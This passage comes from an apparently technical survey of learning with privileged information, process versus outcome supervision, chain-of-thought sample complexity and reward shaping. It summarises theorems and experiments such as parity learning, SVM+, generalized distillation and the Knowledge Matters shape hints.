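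The species determines all the bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used, which makes them an extreme case of redundancy. A shared layer that carries enough bits to identify the species already carries every attribute. Measured in bits, the extra targets therefore need no extra capacity. That removes one reason for negative transfer, but the attributes may still be harder to learn from pixels than the species, and they may not improve the features.

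The inequality is hard to apply to a real network because width is not measured in bits. A single real number can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information, so a width-one layer has a finite $C$ only if noise or limited precision restricts it. Khan uses the rank of LoRA adapters as a proxy for $C$. These adapters are small trainable additions to a frozen model, and an adapter's rank is the width of the bottleneck inside it. Khan added them to BERT, a language model, and trained them to recognize twelve emotions in text, comparing one adapter shared by all emotions with several adapters that each served a group of similar emotions. The total rank was the same in both arrangements.

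At a total rank of 8, grouping raised the average AUROC (the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one) from 0.708 with one shared adapter to 0.821. If the shared adapter had simply run out of capacity, a higher rank should have improved it, but its score fell from 0.744 at rank 4 to 0.682 at rank 32, while the grouped adapters stayed near 0.81. On a more varied set of eight language tasks, the shared adapter's score stayed between 0.709 and 0.715 from rank 2 to rank 64. These results support separating tasks that interfere, but conflicts during training explain them at least as well as a shortage of capacity does.

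### Training, pretraining and typical cases

The theorems about Privileged ERM and linear sharing describe the solution with the lowest training loss, not how a learner reaches it. A neural network usually has many such solutions that gradient descent could reach. Wu and colleagues prove that a wide shared layer allows each task to keep its own solution, but in a deep network training may still settle on features that several tasks use. They note that their advice to restrict width contrasts with theories of over-parameterized networks, which can generalize well with far more parameters than examples. The width of a large language model far exceeds the number of extra targets anyone gives it, so the condition $r \ge k$ by itself predicts little about such models.

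A VC bound for a class of networks is the same whether the initial weights are random or already distinguish birds, although the pretrained network may need only a small adjustment. PAC-Bayes bounds can account for pretraining, as long as the pretraining data are separate from the new sample. A prior centered on the pretrained network gives nearby solutions a smaller complexity penalty, which is one way to represent the learner's competence separately from class capacity. Pretraining can also reduce the value of privileged information, because a competent model may already infer what the teacher would have added.

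*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) makes that last possibility explicit for models that learn from a dataset in their context. Its theorem assumes that the model cannot recover the privileged information from the context alone. The paper calls a case model-limited if the information is computable from the dataset but the model lacks the capacity to extract it, and data-limited if the dataset is too small to determine the information. A more capable model should therefore gain less from privileged information in the model-limited case, but extra capacity would not supply the missing information in the data-limited case.

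Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic about particular kinds of data. *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) studies how to predict an outcome from initial measurements when the training data also contain measurements taken between the start and the outcome. For example, a doctor might want to predict how a disease will progress from a patient's first visit, with records of later visits available only for past patients. Ordinary least squares fits the outcome directly to the first measurements, whereas the paper's method fits a linear model for each step from one visit to the next, then multiplies the models together.

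Measurements from later visits can be used in training by fitting each visit from the one before, and the outcome from the last visit. If every step is linear with Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions, and each visit depends only on the one before, this stepwise method is provably never worse than least squares fitted to the first visit alone, averaged over datasets of the same size. This holds even though the stepwise method has many more parameters. With ten measurements at each of three visits, it estimates 210 numbers and least squares estimates ten. The guarantee comes from assumptions about how the data arise, which the worst-case bounds of Sharoni and Sabato do not make. The gain also depends on noise. With two visits, it disappears if the outcome follows exactly from the second visit, or if the second visit follows exactly and reversibly from the first.

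When the assumptions fail, the extra measurements can make the learner's predictions worse. Karlsson and colleagues give the example of a positive starting value $X_1$, an intermediate value $X_2 = X_1^2$ and an outcome equal to $\sqrt{X_2}$ plus noise. The outcome is then $X_1$ plus noise, so a straight line from $X_1$ fits it correctly, but two straight lines in sequence, one for each curved step, do not. On three real datasets, one on air pollution and two on clinical problems, the stepwise method was generally better than direct prediction, especially with few examples, but in some cases it was worse. Distillation in this linear setting averages the two fitted models, which lets a learner trade the lower variance of the stepwise estimate against its possible bias.

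## Theorems about feedback on intermediate steps

In theory, feedback on each step adds little if a learner already has data that cover good solutions, but it can save an exponential amount of work if the learner must find good solutions by itself and almost never succeeds.

### Turning totals into step rewards

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares outcome supervision with process supervision. Each attempt, or *trajectory*, has $H$ steps. At step $h$, a policy takes an action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ and earns a reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. Process data list the reward for every step, while outcome data list only the total $R$. The learner has $n$ trajectories from an old policy and must find a better policy without making new attempts.

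Jia and colleagues turn totals into step rewards with least squares. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, they choose

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{trajectories}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, which is possible if customers buy different combinations. The method fits $\hat r$ on half of the data, uses it to label every step in the other half, and then runs any algorithm designed for process data.

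The danger is that errors cancel. Suppose $\hat r$ is 0.3 too high for one action and 0.3 too low for another that always accompanies it in the data. Every total still fits, but the estimate is wrong for a policy that takes only the first action. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the old policy's data cover what the new policy does. Coverage can refer to whole trajectories $\tau$ or to single actions in single states:

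$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s,a)}$$

Lower values mean better coverage. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions each, and the state records only the step number. The old policy picks each action by flipping a coin, and the new one always picks the first action. The old policy produces the new policy's trajectory on average once in 1,024 attempts, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 1{,}024$. But at each step it picks the new policy's action half the time, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$.

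Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller number is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of the new policy by at most order

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The proof uses the fact that, in this setting, what happens after a state depends only on that state, not on how the policy reached it. Many beginnings lead to the same state, and each can be followed by any of many endings. If the error varied a lot across the beginnings, the errors on the endings could not cancel it in every combination, and some totals would fit badly.

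Even with process data, any algorithm needs at least order $C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Outcome data are therefore no harder to learn from, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Those factors may still matter in practice, because the upper bound on the number of trajectories grows with $H^3$, which is a million when $H = 100$. The number actually needed may be much lower.

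This result applies poorly to language models. When a model writes token by token, the state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The last state contains the entire trajectory, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and point to robotics as a setting where the two numbers can differ greatly.

### Parity

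The theorem of Jia and colleagues is about the number of examples needed, not the computing time. Final answers can contain enough information and still be practically impossible to learn from, as with the encrypted species names.

The standard example is *parity*. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of $d/2$ positions is odd or even. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million possible subsets. Each labeled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a few more than 32 examples usually identify the right subset, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly.

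Gradient descent has much more trouble, because partly correct guesses do no better than chance. A guess that includes 15 of the 16 hidden positions predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, since the missing bit is random. The parities of any two different subsets agree on half of all inputs, so the gradient of the average loss is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, use an earlier result of this kind to show that a network's error stays near 50% unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$. This result applies to full gradient descent, and they note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random examples at a time, can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point.

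Intermediate labels remove the difficulty. Suppose the input has eight bits and the hidden positions are 1, 3, 4 and 8. The model first learns to write the parity of bits 1 and 3, then the parity of bits 4 and 8, and then the parity of those two results, which is the answer. With 32 bits and 16 hidden positions, it writes eight parities of pairs, then four, then two, then the answer. Each of the first eight is the parity of two input bits, and there are only 496 possible pairs.

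During training the model sees the correct earlier results, but at test time it has to rely on its own. The chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual predictions, so if each of the 15 predictions is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. Wies and colleagues prove that a wide recurrent network (one that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) learns parity in a polynomial number of updates when trained this way. Their bound grows exponentially with the number of bits that each prediction depends on, which is two with the intermediate labels and $d/2$ without them.

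They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base. On 32 bits, it learned nothing from final answers alone in over two million training steps, but learned the task easily with the intermediate labels. The model was the same size in both cases, so it was large enough to represent the solution, but training on final answers did not find it.

The result extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the output of each gate can serve as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are so hard to learn from answers alone that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict them even slightly better than chance. But whoever supplies the labels must already know the circuit. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels would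 give a similar advantage.

### How many worked solutions a learner needs

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that see either the final answer or the whole chain of steps. An unknown function from a class $\mathcal{F}$ maps the text so far to the next token. After $T$ repetitions, the last token is the answer. The learner knows $\mathcal{F}$ and must learn to predict the answer for new prompts.

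If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, on the order of $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ examples are enough for a fixed error, whether the learner sees whole chains or only the answers. If $\mathcal{F}$ has VC dimension $d$ and the tokens are bits, the bound is of order $Td$ with answers alone and $d \log T$ with whole chains. For $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that is 10,000 examples against about 100, ignoring constants. A visible chain splits into $T$ ordinary examples of next-token prediction. When the chain is hidden, the learner has to allow for up to $2^T$ continuations of each prompt.

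Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that the number of whole chains a learner needs does not have to grow with $T$. If it sees only the answers, the number of examples it needs can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Seeing the steps therefore saves many examples for some classes and very few for others.

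*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a simple method that reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ using on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ chains, the same order as for learning a single yes/no prediction. The method trains several copies of the model on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. Most copies must be correct at each step, but every copy can be wrong at some step. For 1,000 tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, 16 copies are enough.

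The saving in computing time can be greater than the saving in examples. Joshi and colleagues consider a function that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A learner that sees only the answers needs at most on the order of $d^2$ examples, however long the chain. But no algorithm can learn the function from answers alone in polynomial time, under a hardness assumption that would hold if, for example, RSA encryption is hard to break. If the learner also sees the chains, each bit gives one linear inequality on the weights, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy them all.

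Bounds of this kind treat an error in the steps like an error in the answer. They can therefore understate how much the steps reveal about the answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this directly. Let $h^*$ be the true procedure and let $h$ be any candidate whose answers are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The *chain-of-thought information* is

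$$\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon) = \inf_{h} \; -\ln P\big(h \text{ and } h^* \text{ agree on both the steps and the answer}\big)$$

For a finite set of candidates $\mathcal{H}$, the learner needs at most $(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta))/\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ chains, where $\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ is the information per example. Suppose the hardest wrong candidate to rule out gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs but takes different steps from the truth on 50%. The information per example is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ with answers alone and $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ with steps, so one worked solution provides as much information as about 69 plain answers. If the steps have nothing to do with the answer, the ratio is 1.

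These guarantees assume that some function in the class reproduces the demonstrated steps exactly. Under this assumption, the steps never reduce the information available to the learner. But a class may contain a function that produces every correct answer and no function that reproduces any of the demonstrated steps. Every candidate then has the same error on complete chains, so training on them does not favor candidates with correct answers. Altabaa and colleagues show that discarding the steps is better in such a case. A small model trained on rationales from a much larger one could be in this position.

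### When the model almost never succeeds

Demonstrations show the learner a correct solution, but in reinforcement learning it has to find one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study how this search depends on the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning. In their setting, a response has $N$ tokens with $k$ choices each, and each prompt has one correct response. The outcome reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other.

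Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model gives the correct response. On prompts where $\alpha$ is not tiny, outcome rewards are enough. Ignoring logarithms, the number of reward queries needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the right weights separate each correct token from the alternatives. This makes sense because a model that succeeds with probability $\alpha$ needs about $1/\alpha$ attempts to see its first success.

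Prompts differ in difficulty, so a single $\alpha$ cannot describe a whole task. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the *likelihood quantile* of a base model $q$, where $y^*(x)$ is the correct response to prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : P_x(q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Suppose the base model succeeds with probability 0.05 on 90% of prompts and $10^{-20}$ on the rest. To reach 20% error, the model does not need to solve any of the hard prompts, so $\mathcal{Q}_q(0.2) = 0.05$ and the search term is $1/0.05 = 20$. To reach 5% error, it must also solve some of the hard prompts, so $\mathcal{Q}_q(0.05) = 10^{-20}$ and the search term is $10^{20}$.

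A process reward greatly shortens the search if the learner can check each token before it writes the next. If a response has 20 tokens with 10 choices each, a random response is correct with probability $10^{-20}$, and at a billion attempts per second the first success would take about 3,200 years on average. If the learner instead guesses each token until it passes the check, it needs about 10 checks per token, or 200 in all.

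The saving depends on how competent the base model already is. If it gets each token right with the same probability, given a correct beginning, the averages are:

| Chance of each correct token | Chance of a correct response | Full attempts until one is correct | Token checks until the response is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{20}$ | 200 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about a million | 40 |
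| 90% | 12% | 8 | 22 |

In the last row, eight full attempts contain about 160 tokens, so checking each token still reduces the work, but only by a factor of about seven. The model in the middle row benefits most clearly in practice, because it is good at single steps but almost never completes a response.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that process rewards reduce the worst-case number of queries from order $(k^N + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to order $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. They also prove that, with outcome rewards, some tasks and base models require exponentially many queries whatever algorithm the learner uses. More pretraining raises the likelihood quantile, but in the worst case the quantile stays at $k^{-N}$ until the model has seen almost enough labeled examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ without reinforcement learning.

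In their simulation, each response had 128 tokens, with 32 choices per token, and prompts fell into 32 clusters. For four of these clusters, the base model's probability of a correct response was below $10^{-12}$. Training with outcome rewards left the average for those four at zero, while training with process rewards raised it.

They also estimated likelihood quantiles for two versions of the language model Qwen3-8B on 500 math problems. The version with further training did better at most quantiles, but on the hardest problems both versions had an estimated success rate of zero. This is weak evidence for the barrier because each estimate came from 64 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would usually fail all 64.

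### Dense rewards that keep the best policy

A reward for every step can make search easier, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0.1 for every valid step. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, while 30 valid but pointless steps followed by a wrong answer earn 3.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of dense reward that avoids this problem. It uses a *potential* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. When an action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the new reward is

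$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma_d\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount $\gamma_d$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. (It has nothing to do with the margin $\gamma$.) *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof, in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_d^t\big[\gamma_d\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma_d^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right shrinks to zero if the process never ends, and if $\gamma_d$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. For attempts that end, setting $\Phi = 0$ in every final state makes this term zero. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it does not depend on the policy. All policies therefore keep their order, including those a small model can reach, so the best of these stays the same.

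In the example, let $\Phi$ be 0.1 times the number of valid steps so far, and zero once the attempt ends. With no discounting, the model earns 0.1 for each valid step and loses all of these bonuses at the end, so the padded solution earns 0 in total and the correct one earns 1. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single transitions in a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

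Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward for transitions can change the best policy in some environment unless it is a difference of potentials, apart from rescaling the original reward. Such a reward may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, for example, reward every token that continues a correct beginning. This reward is not a difference of potentials, but the correct response still earns the most because all responses in their setting have the same length and only one is correct.

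The same idea explains which step rewards a developer can safely derive from outcomes. A common method starts many attempts from a given step and counts how often they succeed. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the *change* in this success rate (the advantage) preserves the best policy, while rewarding the success rate itself can fail. Suppose move A leads to two possible continuations, one that always works and one that never does, and the current policy picks between them at random. After move B, every continuation succeeds 80% of the time. The success rates add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 along the best path through A and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 through B, so rewarding them favors B, although A can succeed every time. If the initial success rate is $v$, the changes add up to $1 - v$ through A and $0.8 - v$ through B, so rewarding the changes correctly favors A.

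The potential also determines how much a dense reward helps. In the example with 20 tokens, let $\Phi$ be 1 while the response is still correct and 0 after the first mistake or at the end. The model then loses one point as soon as it writes a wrong token, which gives it the same information as checking every token. But defining this potential requires knowing which beginnings can still lead to the correct response. A poor potential also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may not make that policy easier to find.

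### What the exponential gap depends on

Text is difficult for the same reason under the bound of Jia and colleagues and that of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, although the two results seem to conflict. A policy that is always correct gives the correct response with probability 1, and the base model gives it with probability $\alpha$, so the coverage coefficient is $1/\alpha$ when the state is the whole text so far. If $\alpha = 10^{-20}$, the guarantee of Jia and colleagues holds only with more than $10^{20}$ trajectories, which makes it useless in practice.

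Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe their barrier as computational, not statistical. The number of different prompts stays modest, but the number of reward queries becomes very large. Replacing the true reward with a learned reward model does not help, because the learner still has to search for a response that the model scores as correct. Parity and the threshold functions of Joshi and colleagues show a similar gap, since a modest number of answers can determine the function even when finding it is hard.

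Process labels on a fixed set of poor attempts would not remove the barrier either. Among random responses in the example, 10% have the first token correct, 1% have the first two correct, and one in a trillion has the first twelve correct. Labeling every step of those attempts would reveal almost nothing about the later tokens, unless the model could infer them from the earlier ones. The exponential saving comes from using the feedback during the search, either by retrying a token immediately or by improving the policy and then making new attempts.

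The search also relies on perfect checks. Suppose a check always accepts the correct token but also accepts 5% of wrong guesses. With 10 equally likely choices, an accepted token is correct with probability $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05) \approx 69\%$, so all 20 tokens are correct in only about 0.06% of attempts. If the learner can also verify the final answer and start again, it needs about 230,000 checks on average, compared with 200 when checks are perfect, but still far fewer than $10^{20}$. A more competent model is less sensitive to these errors. If it guesses each token correctly half the time, the same faulty checks produce a correct response in about 38% of attempts. These calculations assume random errors, but a learned process reward model may accept the same bad step every time.

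Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model is linear because they freeze the features it computes from the text and train only one layer of weights on top. They assume that some setting of those weights prefers the correct token at every step by a margin of at least $\gamma$. Every learner in the theorem therefore has the capacity to represent the solution, and its training problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. A real network may lack the necessary features, and perfect checks could then guide it to a correct response without enabling it to produce one unaided.

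Finally, the assumption of a single correct response makes outcome rewards look worse than they often are. A math problem usually has many correct solutions, and all of them earn a reward based on the final answer. The relevant $\alpha$ is then the sum of their probabilities, which can be large even when each solution is extremely unlikely.

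## Experiments with attributes and other information available only in training

Extra information that people supply about each training example usually brings small gains, and these shrink as the training set grows. The main exception is a task that networks failed to learn until they received labels for an intermediate step, though better training methods later made those labels unnecessary.

Each of these experiments compares similar learners with and without the extra information, so it can show the effect of that information. But the learners are linear classifiers and small networks, and neither the gains nor the failures will necessarily recur in large pretrained models. A large model may already have learned what an attribute label would add, or it may be able to use a signal that a small network can't.

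### Easy and hard photographs

Sharmanska and colleagues tested whether a classifier learns better when its training includes information about which photographs are hard. Their method, Margin Transfer, first trains an SVM on the privileged information alone. The score $\rho_i = y_i f^*(x_i^*)$ measures how far example $i$ lies on the correct side of that classifier's boundary. A second SVM then trains on the photographs, with $\rho_i$ as the target for example $i$ instead of the usual 1. The method raises any target below 0.1 to 0.1. If one grebe has $\rho = 2$ and another has $\rho = -0.5$, their targets are 2 and 0.1, so training does little to fit the second bird.

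The first test used ten kinds of animal, with 100 training photographs of each and 85 attributes such as color and body parts as privileged information. In the table of accuracies, Margin Transfer beat an ordinary SVM on 31 of the 45 pairs of animals, lost on 13 and tied on one (32 wins according to the text). The average gain was only about 0.35 percentage points, with results ranging from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 1.3. SVM+, which estimates each example's slack from the privileged information, won on 27 pairs.

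The image classifier did not learn most of the information in the attributes. When telling hippopotamuses from rats, an SVM was right 77.8% of the time with photographs and 88.4% with attributes, but Margin Transfer reached only 79.7%. The test is weak evidence about attributes labeled by people, because a separate model estimated these attributes from the photographs.

Bounding boxes, which mark where the object is, helped more. With the contents of the box as privileged information, SVM+ improved the recognition of 14 out of 17 kinds of snake and five out of six kinds of ball. The average gain over all 17 kinds of snake was 1.3 points. For rugby balls, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.9%, although a classifier given only the contents of the box reached 71.1%. Privileged information can therefore help even when it is less useful for classification on its own than the ordinary input. But SVM+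 also has an extra parameter to tune, which may have contributed to the gain, and only a control with random boxes could rule this out.

Product descriptions didn't help when they were added in training to classify photographs of ties and earrings. A classifier that used the descriptions was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 90.3% for one that used the images. Margin Transfer and SVM+, which used the descriptions only in training, reached 90.1% and 89.0%. Sharmanska and colleagues attribute this to the text making nearly every example easy, so that the text classifier's scores separated the two classes without indicating which images were hard.

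Crowd workers also sorted photographs of eight animals from easiest to hardest, and Margin Transfer used the rankings as its targets. The workers found an animal easy when it was clearly visible in the center, and hard when it was small, partly hidden or pictured with humans. Accuracy rose on 18 of the 28 pairs of animals and fell on ten. The average gain was about 0.1 points, which is small compared with the standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6 points on most single pairs. The rankings improved accuracy on all seven pairs that included the giant panda, while attributes had reduced it on four of those seven. But overall, the workers' rankings correlated only weakly with how hard the images were for the classifier, which may rely on different features than people do.

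### When a teacher's advantage reaches the student

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tried the teacher-student method, which they call generalized distillation, on four simulated problems. Each had 200 training examples with 50 random features. Both teacher and student were logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers that output probabilities. The table gives test accuracy.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
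|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The features without their noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first problem, random noise had flipped some of the labels. Without a teacher, the student must estimate 50 weights from those noisy labels. The teacher's only input is a single number, the distance, so it only has to learn how distance relates to the label, and its probabilities are almost free of the noise. With 200 of these probabilities as targets and 50 unknown weights, the student can recover the boundary almost exactly.

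In the second problem, the teacher gets clean features and the student gets the same features with noise added. The teacher has no information about that noise, so it can't help the student remove it. Even a student with the true weights would be right only 75% of the time. The last problem is harder still, because the student's input doesn't show which three features count for a given example. A student of any size, even with all 50 weights, would be right less than 60% of the time.

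Provodin and colleagues reran the two successful simulations with more data. In the first, the teacher improved performance by 8 points with 200 examples, 3 with 500, 1 with 1,000 and 0 with 2,000. In the second, the improvement was 12 points with 200 examples and disappeared only at 5,000.

Other gains turned out to have little to do with privileged information. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained a student on handwritten digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels, with a teacher that saw the full 28×28 images. After 50 passes through the data, the student beat a network trained without a teacher, but Provodin and colleagues found that the difference soon vanished when training continued. The comparison had also favored the student because its teacher needed another 50 passes.

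In another experiment, the student predicted the forces in a robot arm's joints. Provodin and colleagues found that the original code divided the teacher's predictions by a setting called the temperature, so a high temperature pushed the student's targets toward zero. A student trained on targets of exactly zero did best, so the gain came from shrinking the targets.

Provodin and colleagues also examined TRAM (transfer and marginalize), a method that trains a network's shared features together with an output that receives the privileged information, then trains a second output without it. In a simulation, 30% of the labels were random, and the privileged information identified which ones. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it learned just as fast when a constant zero replaced the privileged information, so the changed architecture caused the speedup. The ordinary network caught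 up after enough training. TRAM's developers had earlier reported a slight gain on a full-size network and no gain when 75% of its parameters were removed. Provodin and colleagues suspect that the larger network was undertrained. If so, the apparent effect of model size was an effect of training time.

Finally, they tested both methods on four real datasets. The first two rows of the table use a rescaled AUROC, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the other rows use accuracy in percent.

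| Task | Teacher | Network alone | Distilled student | TRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy an item? | 73.2 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Does a patient have heart disease? | 67.4 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Is an asteroid hazardous? | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Does a person smoke or drink? | 73.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 |

The privileged information improved the teacher in every case, by as much as ten points on the shopper data, where it recorded clicks and items added to the cart. The students did not improve as a result.

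A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a label depends on $d_x$ ordinary features and $d_z$ privileged ones, all independent of one another, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\|v\|^2$ be the variance that the privileged features contribute. With $n$ examples, Provodin and colleagues derive these errors in the student's weights, leaving out a smaller term in the second:

$$\text{alone: } \frac{d_x(\sigma^2 + \|v\|^2)}{n - d_x - 1} \qquad \text{with a teacher: } \frac{d_x\|v\|^2}{n - d_x - 1} + \frac{d_x\sigma^2}{n - d_x - d_z - 1}$$

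If $d_x = 50$, $d_z = 10$, $n = 200$ and both variances are 1, the error rises from 0.67 to 0.70. The teacher's predictions include the contribution of the privileged features, which the student can't predict and which therefore acts as noise. The teacher also has more weights to estimate.

Unlabeled data can change whether distillation helps, because a teacher can label them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues gave a teacher 300 labeled color photographs and trained a student on noisy copies. Distillation on those 300 photographs did not help the student, but the student improved significantly when the teacher also labeled the rest of the 50,000 training images. Some of that gain may come from the additional labeled examples, which a teacher without privileged information could also supply.

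Defenders of privileged information can reply that these results are consistent with their claims. Lopez-Paz and colleagues wrote that a teacher helps most when data are scarce, and the real datasets whose sizes Provodin and colleagues report had about 90,000 to 900,000 records. In both successful simulations, the teacher also received the distance to the boundary, or the few features needed to compute it, but for the asteroid and smoker data, Provodin and colleagues set aside some existing columns as privileged.

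The reply is sound, but it leaves a much narrower claim. Provodin and colleagues accept that privileged information helps in small, stylized problems, but doubt that anyone can obtain such precise information in practice. Where someone can, it may be very valuable. In the first simulation, 200 distances helped the student as much as roughly 1,800 more labels, which would matter in fields such as medicine, where each new case can be expensive.

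### Hints that make a task learnable

Extra labels can matter far more when a task combines two difficult steps. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, generated black-and-white images that each contained three small shapes. The shapes came in ten types and varied in position, rotation and size. The label was 1 if all three shapes were the same type and 0 otherwise. For each of the image's 64 blocks, a hint gave the type of shape in the block or marked it as empty. The label carries at most one bit, while the hints together carry up to about 25 bits and determine the label.

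Their network had two parts. The first applied the same small network to every block and produced 11 numbers for each, one per type of shape and one for an empty block. The second took all 704 numbers as input and predicted the label. With hints, the first part learned to identify the shapes before the second learned to compare them. Without hints, both learned from the label alone. The table shows error on new images, where guessing gives 50%.

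| Learner | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbor methods also stayed close to 50%. In a first version, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) reported that no algorithm did better than chance without hints. The later results are less absolute. The two-part network learned a good deal from 80,000 images, and a version with a larger hidden layer and extensive tuning reduced the error to 6.7%.

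The two-part network had the same design with and without the hints, so model size can't explain their effect. Another experiment shows that the hints helped mainly by giving the network a good starting point. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, the network still got 39% of new images wrong. It then trained on labels alone, and by the 18th pass it made no errors on training or new images. The same network did not find this solution from a random start.

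Gülçehre and Bengio think hints address two problems. The convolutional network got about half of its training images wrong, which is a failure of optimization. The two-part network without hints fitted its training images perfectly at all three sizes but generalized poorly to new ones. More data did not easily fix this, since a version trained on more than a million freshly generated images still had an error of 27.5%.

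Better training methods later made the hints unnecessary. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task without them, using an ordinary fully connected network with 98.5% fewer parameters than the one they compared it with. They used a newer optimizer, a different way of setting the initial weights, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. On 80,000 images, the network's error was 1%. The shape task therefore differs from learning parity with full gradient descent, where Wies and colleagues proved a barrier. A small network had enough capacity for the shape task, and the earlier failure depended on the training method.

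A larger network doesn't reliably solve such problems either. Ramapuram and Webb built a harder task, in which a network must judge whether eight symbols form four matching pairs. VGG-19, an image network with 139 million parameters, stayed near chance at 50.9%, and ResNet-34, with 21 million, averaged 78.8%. A network with 918,000 parameters reached 100%. Its design adds up evidence for each type of symbol across the whole image, which suits a counting task. Researchers can therefore supply knowledge about the task through the architecture as well as through extra labels.

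### Forcing predictions through attributes

The hints used to train the first part of the shape network completely determined the answer. Attributes of real objects rarely do, so a model that must base its prediction on them can lose accuracy. Koh and colleagues found such a loss with birds but not with knee x-rays.

The x-ray task was to grade knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also recorded ten features of each knee, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A network that predicted these features first, then the grade from them, had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a network that predicted the grade directly. It also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the direct network. A network trained to predict the features alongside the grade had an error of 0.425, so predicting the features first worked at least as well here.

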